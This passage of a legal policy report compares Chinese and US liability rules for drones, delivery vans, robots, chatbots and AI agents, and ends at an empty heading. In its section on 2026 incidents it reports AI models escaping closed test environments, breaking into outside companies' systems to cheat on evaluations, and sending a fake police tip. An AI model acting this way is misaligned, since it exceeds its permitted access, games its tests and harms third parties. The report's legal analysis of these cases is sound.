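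| Japan | Compulsory insurer, then the operating company or its voluntary insurer | Manufacturer, if there was a defect | Permit holder, through instructions or loss of its permit | Mainly individuals | Reports to police; officials have explained some incidents |
| United States | Usually the liable company's insurer | Operating company or manufacturer, depending on state law | In California, the manufacturer, through a notice without a fine | Individuals and companies | Federal crash reports, published individually |
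| EU rules | Compulsory motor insurer, under national liability law | Manufacturer, with presumptions that help prove a defect | Left to member states | Left to member states | Manufacturers report safety problems to approval authorities |

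## Chinese law on harm from drones, robots and AI software

If a robot in a shopping centre knocks someone over, the injured person's claim starts from Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who harms another person through fault to compensate them. The claimant has to prove the fault, the loss and the causal link between them. There is no motor-vehicle party to sue and no compulsory insurer to pay first.

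Liability without fault needs a specific legal basis. The Civil Code provides one for defective products, as it does for two other groups of cases that matter here:

- **Aircraft (Article 1238).** The operator of a civil aircraft is liable for the damage it causes, unless the victim caused that damage intentionally.
- **Highly dangerous activities (Articles 1236 and 1240).** Anyone who harms others through highly dangerous work is liable. Article 1240 names work at height, high voltage, underground excavation and high-speed rail. The operator can escape liability by proving force majeure or that the victim acted intentionally, and pays less if the victim was grossly negligent.

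If no such rule applies and nobody was at fault, the victim usually bears the loss. Article 1186 lets a court divide the loss between two blameless parties only where another law provides for this. A blameless pedestrian who loses 1 million yuan in an unexplained robotaxi crash should recover all of it, but could recover nothing after an unexplained accident with a cleaning robot.

### Drones

Drone operators face stricter liability than most car drivers. The drone flight regulation, which the State Council and the Central Military Commission put into force on 1 January 2024, sets no compensation standard. Article 56 refers to civil liability under other laws, and Article 58 applies the Civil Aviation Law, among others, to matters the regulation does not cover. The legislature adopted a full revision of that law on 27 December 2025, and the revision took effect on 1 July 2026, according to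 Xinhua's *China adopts revised Civil Aviation Law* (2025).

The Civil Aviation Law covers all aircraft except those on military, customs, police or firefighting missions. Read literally, that includes drones, and the revised law has an article on them. A court might still decline to apply rules written for airliners to a 200-gram toy drone, in which case the victim would have to prove fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

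Aviation law specifies who must pay more precisely than the road traffic law does. The operator is whoever uses the aircraft, but an owner who lets someone else use it and keeps control of its navigation remains the operator. A court treats the registered owner as the operator unless the owner proves that someone else was. These rules date from the original 1995 law, and the first draft of the revision kept them.

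Suppose a restaurant hires a delivery company, whose drone fails to adjust for a gust of wind and falls on a pedestrian, causing losses of 1 million yuan. The delivery company controls the flight, so it is the operator and owes the full amount even if neither its staff nor its software was at fault. If the pedestrian was 30% to blame for stepping over a barrier into the landing area, they would still recover everything under Article 1238 alone, because they were careless but did not intend the harm. The first draft of the revised aviation law, like the 1995 text, reduces compensation for a victim's own fault. The aviation law would probably prevail because it is more specific, leaving the pedestrian with 700,000 yuan.

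The aviation rules apply to damage from an aircraft "in flight". According to the government's explanation of the first draft, this period used to run from engine start to engine shutdown. To give people on the ground more protection, the draft extended it to run from when all external doors are closed until any one of them is opened. Many drones have no doors, so if a rotor cuts a bystander's hand just before take-off, a court will have to find another way to decide when the flight began.

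#### Insurance

Article 12 of the drone regulation requires liability insurance for all commercial flights, and for non-commercial flights with drones above the "light" class. A light drone can weigh up to 7 kilograms at take-off and fly at up to 100 km/h. A hobbyist whose 5-kilogram drone hits a child may therefore have no insurance and have to pay for the whole loss personally. The regulation sets no minimum amount of cover. Operators who fly without required insurance face a fine of 2,000 to 20,000 yuan, and in serious cases a company can lose its operating certificate.

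A policy may also pay the victim nothing if the drone was flown illegally. China United Property Insurance's drone policy for Shenzhen covers injuries from a drone or anything that falls from it, but not if the insured used it unlawfully or broke the authorities' flight requirements. By contrast, a car's compulsory insurer has to pay an injured person even if the driver was drunk, and can then recover the money from the driver. Drone victims need the same protection, since a drone that flies where it should not is more likely to hurt someone.

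#### Registration, human control and reporting

Owners must register their drones under their real names, and manufacturers must give each drone a unique product code. Drones in all but the largest classes must also broadcast identifying information in flight, which could help a victim find the owner of a drone that flew away. Two mandatory standards, one on registration and one on in-flight identification, took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025).

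The regulation's weight classes also depend on human control. A drone counts as micro, light or small only if a person can take over at any point in the flight. On the wording of Article 62, a 3-kilogram drone that nobody could take over would be a "medium" drone, the class for aircraft of up to 150 kilograms. Its maker would need an airworthiness permit, and whoever flew it would need a licence. According to CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), Article 34 of the revised Civil Aviation Law puts the permit requirement into national law but leaves the exemptions to other rules.

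The transport ministry's drone safety rules of 2024 sort operations by risk into open, specific and certified classes. Under the regulation, a company also needs approval to fly over a crowd, drop goods or operate a swarm. The organiser of a flight has *zhuti zeren* (primary responsibility) for its safety, but the term does not establish who compensates a victim. The same is true in Beijing's rules for carmakers and robotaxi companies.

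If a flight safety problem occurs, the organiser must report it to the air traffic authorities within 24 hours of landing, whether or not anyone is injured. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the report. The first draft of the revised Civil Aviation Law went further for aircraft accidents, requiring investigators to publish a report within 12 months or explain their progress. This requirement would be a useful model for serious robotaxi crashes such as the one in Zhuzhou.

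### Delivery vehicles

Small driverless vans already carry parcels and groceries in many Chinese cities. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law calls them "functional unmanned vehicles" but does not define the term. In Newly Possible's translation, Article 103 leaves their management to measures that "relevant competent authorities" will write, without naming a lead ministry or setting a deadline.

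The most important issue for those measures is whether these vans are motor vehicles. Current law defines a motor vehicle as one that is driven on the road by an engine or motor and carries people or goods, which fits a delivery van reasonably well. But officials have sometimes treated the vans more like electric bicycles. In 2021, for example, Beijing's demonstration zone began managing them as non-motor vehicles.

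The classification can decide whether an injured person receives anything. Suppose a delivery van hits a blameless pedestrian because of a software error that nobody could have prevented. If the van is a motor vehicle, its side owes the pedestrian's full loss under Article 91 of the draft, with compulsory insurance paying the first part. If it is a non-motor vehicle, Article 92 makes only the party at fault pay, so the pedestrian may receive nothing without proof of a defect or of substandard driving that the court accepts as fault.

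Article 91 protects the non-motor side in a collision with a car because that side is usually a person on a bicycle. Treating the van as a non-motor vehicle gives the delivery company the same protection. If the van swerved into a car whose driver had done nothing wrong, the driver's side could still owe the company up to 10% of the damage to its van.

Non-motor vehicles also have no compulsory insurance. Article 25 of the draft only encourages owners of electric bicycles to insure them, and Article 24 lets each province decide which non-motor vehicles need registration. The national measures should apply the motor-vehicle liability rules to these vans, as Shantou's draft does, and require insurance, even if they let the vans use cycle lanes.

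Many of these vehicles also operate inside housing estates and on campuses. Under Article 94 of the draft, police who receive a report of a crash off the public road handle it by reference to the same law, so the victim could get an accident determination.

### Humanoid and service robots

The Civil Code has no article on robots. Suppose a shopping centre rents a humanoid robot to greet customers, and it falls on an elderly shopper and breaks her hip. She has three possible claims.

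Article 1198 of the Civil Code requires the operator of a shopping centre to take reasonable care of the people in it. A visitor injured by a rented robot could argue that the centre should have kept the robot behind a barrier or had someone watching it. She could also sue the rental company under Article 1165, for example if the company had ignored a failing joint in the robot. Both claims depend on fault. The Code's rule for rented cars does not apply to robots, so a court would examine each company's conduct separately.

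Her third claim is against the manufacturer for a defect, because the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 places AI products with a physical form under product liability. If a robot falls over while standing on a dry, level floor, the fall is good initial evidence of a defect. A defect would be much harder to prove if another customer had pushed the robot.

She could argue that operating a humanoid robot is a highly dangerous activity. The argument is weak for a slow robot that hands out leaflets, but stronger for a heavy one that runs or lifts loads near a crowd. Article 1240 does not list robots, so a court that relied on the general words of Article 1236 would have to explain why this robot was more like a high-voltage cable than an escalator.

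Chinese law treats harm by animals more strictly than harm by robots. If a real dog had knocked the shopper down, its keeper would be liable under Article 1245 without proof of fault, but could reduce or avoid liability by proving that she caused her own injury intentionally or through gross negligence. A robot dog of the same weight and speed falls under Article 1165, which requires her to prove fault. It is hard to see why an injured person should have to prove more when the dog is a robot.

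Workers are better protected than customers. An employee injured by a robot at work can normally claim from work-injury insurance, which pays without proof of fault. A visitor hurt by a household robot would have to show that the householder used it carelessly, or bring a product claim against a manufacturer that may be in another city or country.

### The chatbot that promised to pay

These rules are harder to apply to AI software that causes harm without a physical machine. The leading decision comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

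On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. Its answer included false information about one of the university's campuses. Liang corrected it, but the chatbot generated replies maintaining that the campus existed and offering 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. When Liang supplied information from the university's website, the chatbot generated a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

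The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It announced the result on 29 December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The judgment itself was not public when they wrote the article. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, when news reports appeared.

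#### The promise

The court held that the promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. An AI system is not a person in civil law, so it cannot make its own legal commitments or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to set or communicate an offer of compensation, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated statement.

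The last two reasons depend on the facts. If an online shop connects a chatbot to its refund system and tells customers that the chatbot can approve refunds, the shop has chosen to communicate its decisions through the chatbot. A customer whose refund of 300 yuan is approved has good reason to rely on the approval. The Hangzhou decision would be of little help to the shop, although the shop might still dispute an approval for 3 million yuan as an obvious mistake.

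#### Fault and the duty of care

The court applied Article 1165 because it regarded the chatbot as a service, not a product. It also worried that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. Judge Xiao Wan, who heads one of the court's divisions, wrote in a comment published with the newspaper report that strict liability at this early stage could discourage innovation.

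Under the fault rule, the court described three duties for a provider:

- **Prohibited content.** The provider must review strictly for harmful or illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve the result, so the provider is at fault if its system generates such content at all.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them at the right moment when a question affects an important interest.
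- **Accuracy.** It must use the technical measures common in the industry, such as having the system look up documents before it answers. It does not have to guarantee that every answer is correct.

The company was not at fault because it had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used common methods to improve accuracy. Liang also had no evidence of a missed application or lost money, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply.

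The outcome could well be different if someone were physically hurt. Liang claimed only financial loss, and Chinese courts are more cautious about imposing liability for that than for bodily injury. According to CTILS, the court indicated that services in healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards and protect users' safety. CTILS considers it an open question what a provider must do when false output could lead to mental harm or death, especially among children and other vulnerable users. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, proposed that a person should take over a companion chatbot's conversation if the user threatens suicide.

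Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls the ruling a precedent. That ruling is likely to influence other Chinese courts, but they do not have to follow it. Providers can also lose in Hangzhou. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) reports that, in an unfair competition case, a court there ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan because their AI writing tools had produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The tools were meant to write promotional posts, so the companies could hardly present the fake ones as unpredictable errors.

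### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a database, with little step-by-step direction, but much of the Chinese regulation that applies to it concerns the content AI systems generate. The 2023 measures on generative AI, which the Hangzhou court relied on, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but labels do not help a person whose medicine an agent has ordered incorrectly.

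Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to refill prescriptions. The agent orders ten times the right dose, and a patient falls seriously ill. The pharmacy would probably be at fault if no pharmacist checked the order. It could not shift liability to the agent, as it might to an independent contractor, because under the Hangzhou court's reasoning the agent is not a person and cannot be liable.

The patient might also sue the developer. If the court treated the agent as a service, the developer could point to its warnings and its use of common safety measures. The warnings should count for little, because the patient never saw them. The court's other reasons for rejecting product liability are also weaker here. An agent that refills prescriptions has a specific purpose, someone can test it against correct prescriptions, and its mistakes can kill. But the Supreme People's Court has supported product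 liability for AI products with a physical form, so the patient could not count on its support here.

The 2023 measures do not cover organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the pharmacy built the agent for its own staff, the agent might never have gone through the safety assessment and filing that many public chatbots need. The patient would then have no regulator's file to consult and have to rely on the pharmacy's own records.

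### Reporting failures of AI software

China's cybersecurity law covers some failures of AI software. According to Zhao's (2026) *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* to the National People's Congress, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to strengthen legal accountability. The revised text, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not create a right to compensation.

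The Cyberspace Administration's reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover incidents that harm networks, information systems or data, including those caused by software faults as well as attacks. Most companies have four hours to report an incident graded "relatively large" or above to the provincial cyberspace authority. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A full report is due within 30 days after the company has dealt with the incident.

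An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it leaks the personal information of at least a million people or causes direct economic losses of at least 5 million yuan. If an agent deleted a retailer's stock records and halted sales worth that much, the retailer would probably have to report within four hours. The pharmacy would not have to report under these measures merely because its agent had poisoned one patient. A stoppage like that of Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan might qualify if a shared computer system had failed, so the measures could partly fill the gap in the crash-reporting rules.

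The 2023 measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem and report to the authorities. This duty would apply to a chatbot that explained how to make a bomb, but not to one that recommended the wrong dose of a legal drug.

### Plans for a general AI law

China is still some way from a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but its 2025 plan did not. In 2026 the legislature planned to step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026*. Research comes well before a first reading, and even the road traffic revision took more than a decade to reach that stage.

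### How the rules compare

Systems that act more independently do not necessarily face stricter rules. Liability for harm from a drone that a person steers by hand can arise without fault, while liability for harm from an AI agent that makes hundreds of decisions alone may require fault. Aircraft and cars have special rules because lawmakers saw long ago that they could kill bystanders. Robots and agents are newer and do many different jobs, so the people they injure mostly rely on general law and have more to prove.

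The table leaves out claims against manufacturers for defects. Its entries for robots and agents cover the general national rules described above. Ministries and cities can add to those rules.

| System | Standard of liability | Insurance | Registration | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No fault needed if the victim is a blameless pedestrian or cyclist; fault between vehicles | Compulsory for every motor vehicle | With the traffic police | Driver reports injury crashes to the police immediately |
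| Drone | Operator liable without fault, if the aircraft rules apply | Required for commercial flights and for drones above the light class | Owner registers under their real name | Organiser reports flight safety problems within 24 hours of landing |
| Delivery vehicle | As for a car if it is a motor vehicle; otherwise fault | Compulsory only if it is a motor vehicle | Depends on its classification and on later national measures | Road crashes to the police; other duties left to later measures |
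| Robot | Fault of the user, owner or venue | No general duty | No general duty | Work accidents, if it injures someone at work |
| AI agent | Fault of the user or provider | No general duty | Assessment and filing for many public AI services, not for each agent | Serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours; illegal content |

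## Applying the driving rules to AI agents

To give people harmed by AI agents some of the protection that crash victims have, legislators could borrow six parts of the driving rules: a named responsible party, a record of who was in control, limits on where the system may operate, a burden of proof on the company, compulsory insurance and a power to suspend. Most of these would work reasonably well for an agent inside a hospital or a bank, but much less well for one that gets into the computers of people who have never dealt with it.

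### A change to a medication schedule

Suppose a developer trains an AI model and sells access to it. A software company builds a hospital agent on the model and runs the agent for its customers. At one hospital, a ward manager tells the agent to move evening medicines earlier to reduce the night shift's work. The agent moves a patient's blood thinner from 10 p.m. to 6 p.m. but leaves the old entry in place. The patient receives both doses and bleeds internally. The losses total 1 million yuan, including 100,000 yuan of medical costs.

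Everyone involved can blame someone else. The ward manager gave an ordinary instruction, and the hospital relied on software it had paid for. The software company had tested the agent thoroughly, but with an earlier version of the model. The developer did not know that any hospital was using its model.

Under Article 1218 of the Civil Code, the hospital is liable if it or its staff were at fault. A nurse who gives a second dose four hours after the first without checking the chart has probably been careless, so this patient has a fair chance of winning. The claim would be weaker if the agent had lowered a dose slightly each week and each daily chart had looked normal.

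### The 2026 incidents

American lawmakers have been reacting to a different kind of harm, in which AI models break into computer systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, according to Fortune (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

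The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but it considered the risk no longer hypothetical. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that by the end of September, AI companies had disclosed further incidents, including intrusions into government websites.

It is unclear who would be liable for such an intrusion. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

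The Anthropic incidents involved another company's test environment. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This commits Anthropic to repairing the problem but does not settle which company would owe compensation.

### A named responsible party

A number plate links a car to its owner, and the law can then specify which company is responsible. Pudong's rules specify who is responsible for compensation, and draft Article 97 would specify who is responsible for traffic violations.

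The closest equivalent for an agent is the company that runs it for customers, in the example the software company. That company chose the model, wrote the agent's standing instructions and can switch the agent off, much as a robotaxi company controls its fleet. It would pay the patient first and could then recover the money from the developer or the hospital if either had caused the error. Anyone who ran an agent for their own purposes would be responsible for it in the same way.

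American proposals can hold more than one party responsible. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own use or for use by a third party. The software company and the hospital would both qualify as deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a product liability bill for American states. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably, and allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable.

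Joint liability would let the patient collect the full amount from whichever company could pay. But patients rarely know which model their hospital's software uses, so a single party that has to pay first would be easier for them to find.

The hospital knows which company runs its agent because it has a contract with that company and issues the agent's login. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has no reason to identify itself and may use a stolen password. One model can also run as thousands of copies at once, and a copy may exist for only a few minutes. Legislators could require agents to carry a digital identifier, and banks and hospitals could refuse access to any agent without one, but this would not help with agents that break in.

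Some developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. A person who downloads them can build an agent on a home computer without telling anyone. People also drive cars without plates, but the police can see and stop those cars.

Legislators could require foreign AI companies to appoint a Chinese representative before selling to hospitals, much as draft Article 100 would do for car importers. But this requirement would not reach someone running an agent from a server abroad, because the agent does not have to pass through customs.

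### A record of who was in control

The recorder in an automated car is useful because control passes between the system and a person at a definite moment. Investigators also know from the collision which moment to examine, so 20 seconds of data can be enough.

An agent's log would have to record the instructions it received, the model version, every change it made and every approval a person gave. In the hospital, the log might show that the agent proposed 60 changes and that a pharmacist approved them all with one click. Nobody can check 60 prescriptions in a few seconds, just as no commuter can safely take over a car in one second, so the pharmacist was only formally in control. An approval should count as human control only if the person had enough time and information to refuse. Under this rule, the software company would be responsible if its screen encouraged bulk approvals, and the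 hospital would be if it gave one pharmacist too many wards to check.

Harm from an agent may take months to appear, so companies would have to keep these logs for much longer than robotaxi companies keep video. Chinese hospitals already have to keep inpatient records for at least 30 years, and the agent's log could become part of the patient's file. Under Article 1222 of the Civil Code, a court presumes a hospital was at fault if the hospital hides or destroys medical records. A new law would have to extend that presumption to the software company and the developer.

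Roll Call reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told senators that companies should also preserve an agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. This might show why the agent left the old entry in the schedule. But written reasoning can leave out what led to an action, so a court should give more weight to the log of what the agent did.

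*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper that draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That would give companies a reason to keep records even if they object to the cost. The incentive would be stronger if courts held missing records against them.

### No traffic police

A driver or pedestrian usually knows at once about a crash, and the police investigate. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed the intrusions when they happened, according to Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Anthropic found them by reviewing about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July.

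Officials depend heavily on what companies choose to look for and report. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

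Public lists of incidents are not a substitute for an investigation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. It helps with counting incidents, but nobody visited the scene or questioned the staff to produce it.

The hospital case is easier because health authorities already oversee hospitals. A law could let them demand logs from the software company and the developer, and could give financial regulators the same power over agents in banks. When an agent enters an ordinary company's network, the police or the cyberspace authorities would probably investigate, and they would need engineers who can interpret the logs.

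### Limits on where an agent may act

Draft Article 96 limits an automated-driving system to its design operating conditions, which is practical because a car can measure its speed and location and detect heavy rain.

The equivalent for an agent is a set of permissions. The hospital could let the agent read the whole medication schedule but change only the times of low-risk medicines. Any change to a blood thinner or insulin would need a pharmacist's approval. The hospital's own computer system could enforce these limits by rejecting changes the agent isn't permitted to make.

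The permissions would also help divide responsibility. If the software company had promised that the agent could not alter blood thinners, the company would be responsible for the double dose. If the hospital had removed the restriction to save its pharmacists time, it would bear most of the loss.

General AI agents are much harder than cars to confine to the setting they were approved for. An agent with internet access might, for example, get into a bank's accounts. Engineers can also list the junctions and weather a car may face and test it in advance, but the tasks people give agents are too varied for that.

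The 2026 incidents happened in environments that were supposed to be closed. Mexico Business News reported that Anthropic's three models acted on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation. An agent cannot reliably stop at a boundary it has not detected, so the computer systems around it have to enforce the limit. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls those systems and can remove the restrictions.

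Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc. This could help wherever the agent was running, but it would do little for the patient, because the hospital wanted the agent to change medication schedules.

### The burden of proof

The manufacturer's burden of proof under draft Article 97 covers one narrow question, and the manufacturer usually has the data to answer it.

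A similar rule for the hospital could require the patient to show only that the agent changed the schedule and that the double dose followed. The software company would then have to prove that something else caused the harm, such as a nurse dismissing a clear warning.

The rules could require each party to explain the part it controlled. The developer would answer for the model and its known faults, the software company for the agent's instructions and permissions, and the hospital for its staff's approvals. Placing the whole burden on the developer would be unfair, because it may never have seen the agent's instructions or the hospital's data. If nobody could explain the error, the software company would pay the patient and seek contributions from the others.

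In medical cases, more often than in car crashes, the injury might have happened anyway. Suppose 2 in every 100 patients bleed on the normal dose and 6 in 100 bleed after a double dose. The extra dose injured about four of those six, but nobody can tell which four. A presumption in the patients' favour would compensate all six.

The alternative is to make each patient prove the cause. Since the double dose caused the harm in about two-thirds of cases, a court that required only that it be the more likely cause would also compensate all six patients. A stricter standard of proof could leave all six with nothing. The company made the mistake and was better able to prevent it, so it should bear the loss when the cause is uncertain.

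### Compulsory insurance

If insurance for AI agents had the same limits as China's compulsory motor insurance, the patient would receive 198,000 yuan quickly and claim the remaining 802,000 from the software company. The company would have to buy the policy before it could sell to hospitals, and hospitals could ask to see the certificate. But nobody could check whether a person running a downloaded model at home was insured.

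Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because there are many crashes and most are unrelated, but errors by AI agents may be related. Suppose an insurer covers agents in 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a claim for 1 million yuan. The insurer should expect claims of about 10 million yuan a year. If the hospitals' errors are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years.

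Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that harms a patient in each one. The insurer's average payout is still 10 million yuan a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1 billion yuan in the other. It would have to hold far more money in reserve or buy reinsurance, which would raise the premium.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. As with driving software, updates to AI agents make past claims a poor guide to future ones.

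A law could limit compulsory insurance to uses that insurers understand, such as scheduling medicines, and cap what insurers pay for any single faulty update. A public fund, financed by a levy on AI companies, could pay claims above the cap. Without a cap, compulsory insurance might be so expensive that only the largest software companies could sell to hospitals.

### The power to suspend

Chinese regulators could suspend Apollo Go after the Wuhan stoppage because one company controlled the cars. A health authority could similarly order the software company to switch off the agent's access to medication schedules. The hospital would go back to scheduling medication by hand, and the agent could keep doing safer tasks such as booking rooms.

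Regulators should normally suspend a particular version or function of an AI model, as Newly Possible's translation of draft Article 157 suggests for driving systems. Shutting down the whole model would do more damage, because hundreds of hospitals might use it for unrelated work and some might no longer have enough staff to manage without it.

Suspension is least effective against downloaded models, because a developer can stop selling access but cannot recall files from other people's computers. A Chinese order would also have limited effect on an agent running abroad. Officials could block the service inside China, though a determined user might get around the block.

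Draft Article 101 sets no threshold of danger for a suspension. By contrast, a draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated to American lawmakers would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An agent that endangered a few patients in one hospital would be far below that threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

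The table applies the six parts to the patient and to a company whose network an agent has entered during a test.

| Part of the driving rules | Who would answer to the patient | Who would answer to the outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible party | Software company | Whoever ran the agent, if anyone can identify them |
| Record of control | Software company or hospital, depending on who could really have stopped the change | Probably the developer, which holds most of the records |
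| Limits on operation | Whoever allowed the agent to change blood thinners | Developer or test provider, depending on who left the environment open |
| Burden of proof | Software company first | Developer, once the victim shows that its model got in |
| Compulsory insurance | Software company's insurer | Developer's insurer, if the policy covers testing |
| Power to suspend | Software company, by order of the health authority | Developer, but only for copies it controls |

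### Strict liability for developers

Some American proposals would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the Senate to adopt this rule. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reported that reasonable care would not be a defence under the act.

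The Future of Life Institute's separate strict liability bill would go further in one respect, because victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or even that the agent was outside human control. But it would cover only catastrophic harm, not an injury to one hospital patient.

The case for strict liability is strongest for intrusions like those of 2026. The victims had no contract with anyone involved and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product. The developer had chosen to run the test and was best able to make it safer.

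The best objection to making developers always pay is that they would be paying for other people's carelessness. The software company might skip its tests, and the hospital might let the agent change any medicine. Developers could respond by refusing to sell to hospitals. Even a milder rule has attracted opposition. The AI LEAD Act would hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that it would set back American AI and the economy.

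A right of recourse would answer much of this objection, because the developer could pay the victim and then recover the money from a careless deployer. Legislators would have to define this right clearly. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill voids contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. This protects small customers from unfair terms, but the developer would then need a statutory right to recover from a customer that caused the harm.

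### The SAFE AI Act discussion draft

The most ambitious proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would combine developer liability with direct regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified the proposal partly by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

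A discussion draft that followed in early December would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model.

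The liability rule fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, because OpenAI did not intend its models to attack another company and Hugging Face was clearly a third party. The rule fits the hospital case less well. The ward manager intended the agent to change the schedule, though not to leave a double dose in it, and a court might doubt whether a clerical error is an action "against" the patient. The sponsors could remove this doubt by extending the rule to unintended harm as well as unintended actions.

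Another weakness is the delay before most of the measures take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028. The bill is still a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models.

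### Liability for deployers

A deployer decides what an agent may do and sees the people it affects. Hawley and Murphy's bill reflects this by holding users liable for reckless deployment and developers liable for reckless design. Both could face criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The RISE Act, another 2025 Senate bill, would place more of the risk on professionals. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information such as their systems' known failures and updated it within 30 days of finding a new flaw. VentureBeat reported that doctors would remain liable for how they used the AI. A doctor who approved the double dose could therefore have to pay even if the model had caused the error.

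This is hard on hospitals, which cannot inspect a model and may have little choice of supplier. The counterargument is that a hospital still has some control, because it can limit the agent's permissions, check its changes and refuse to use it for dangerous medicines. The argument from control is persuasive when applied to the software company, which builds the agent and can test it, but less so when applied to a ward pharmacist who has been given 60 changes to approve.

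### Fault with presumptions

A more cautious approach keeps fault or defect as the test but helps the victim prove it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defects. The Hangzhou chatbot decision shows how easily a claim can fail under an ordinary fault rule. Ohm also told senators that common law was flexible enough for new technology, and that state tort law could already hold AI companies to account.

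The Future of Life Institute objected in 2023, during the debate on the EU's AI Liability Directive, that a fault rule would severely limit claimants' ability to obtain evidence about general-purpose AI. Presumptions partly answer this objection, because a company loses if it does not produce its logs. They do not help when complete logs show that everyone was careful. The patient would then bear the loss, while the companies kept the income from the agent.

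### Compulsory insurance as the main rule

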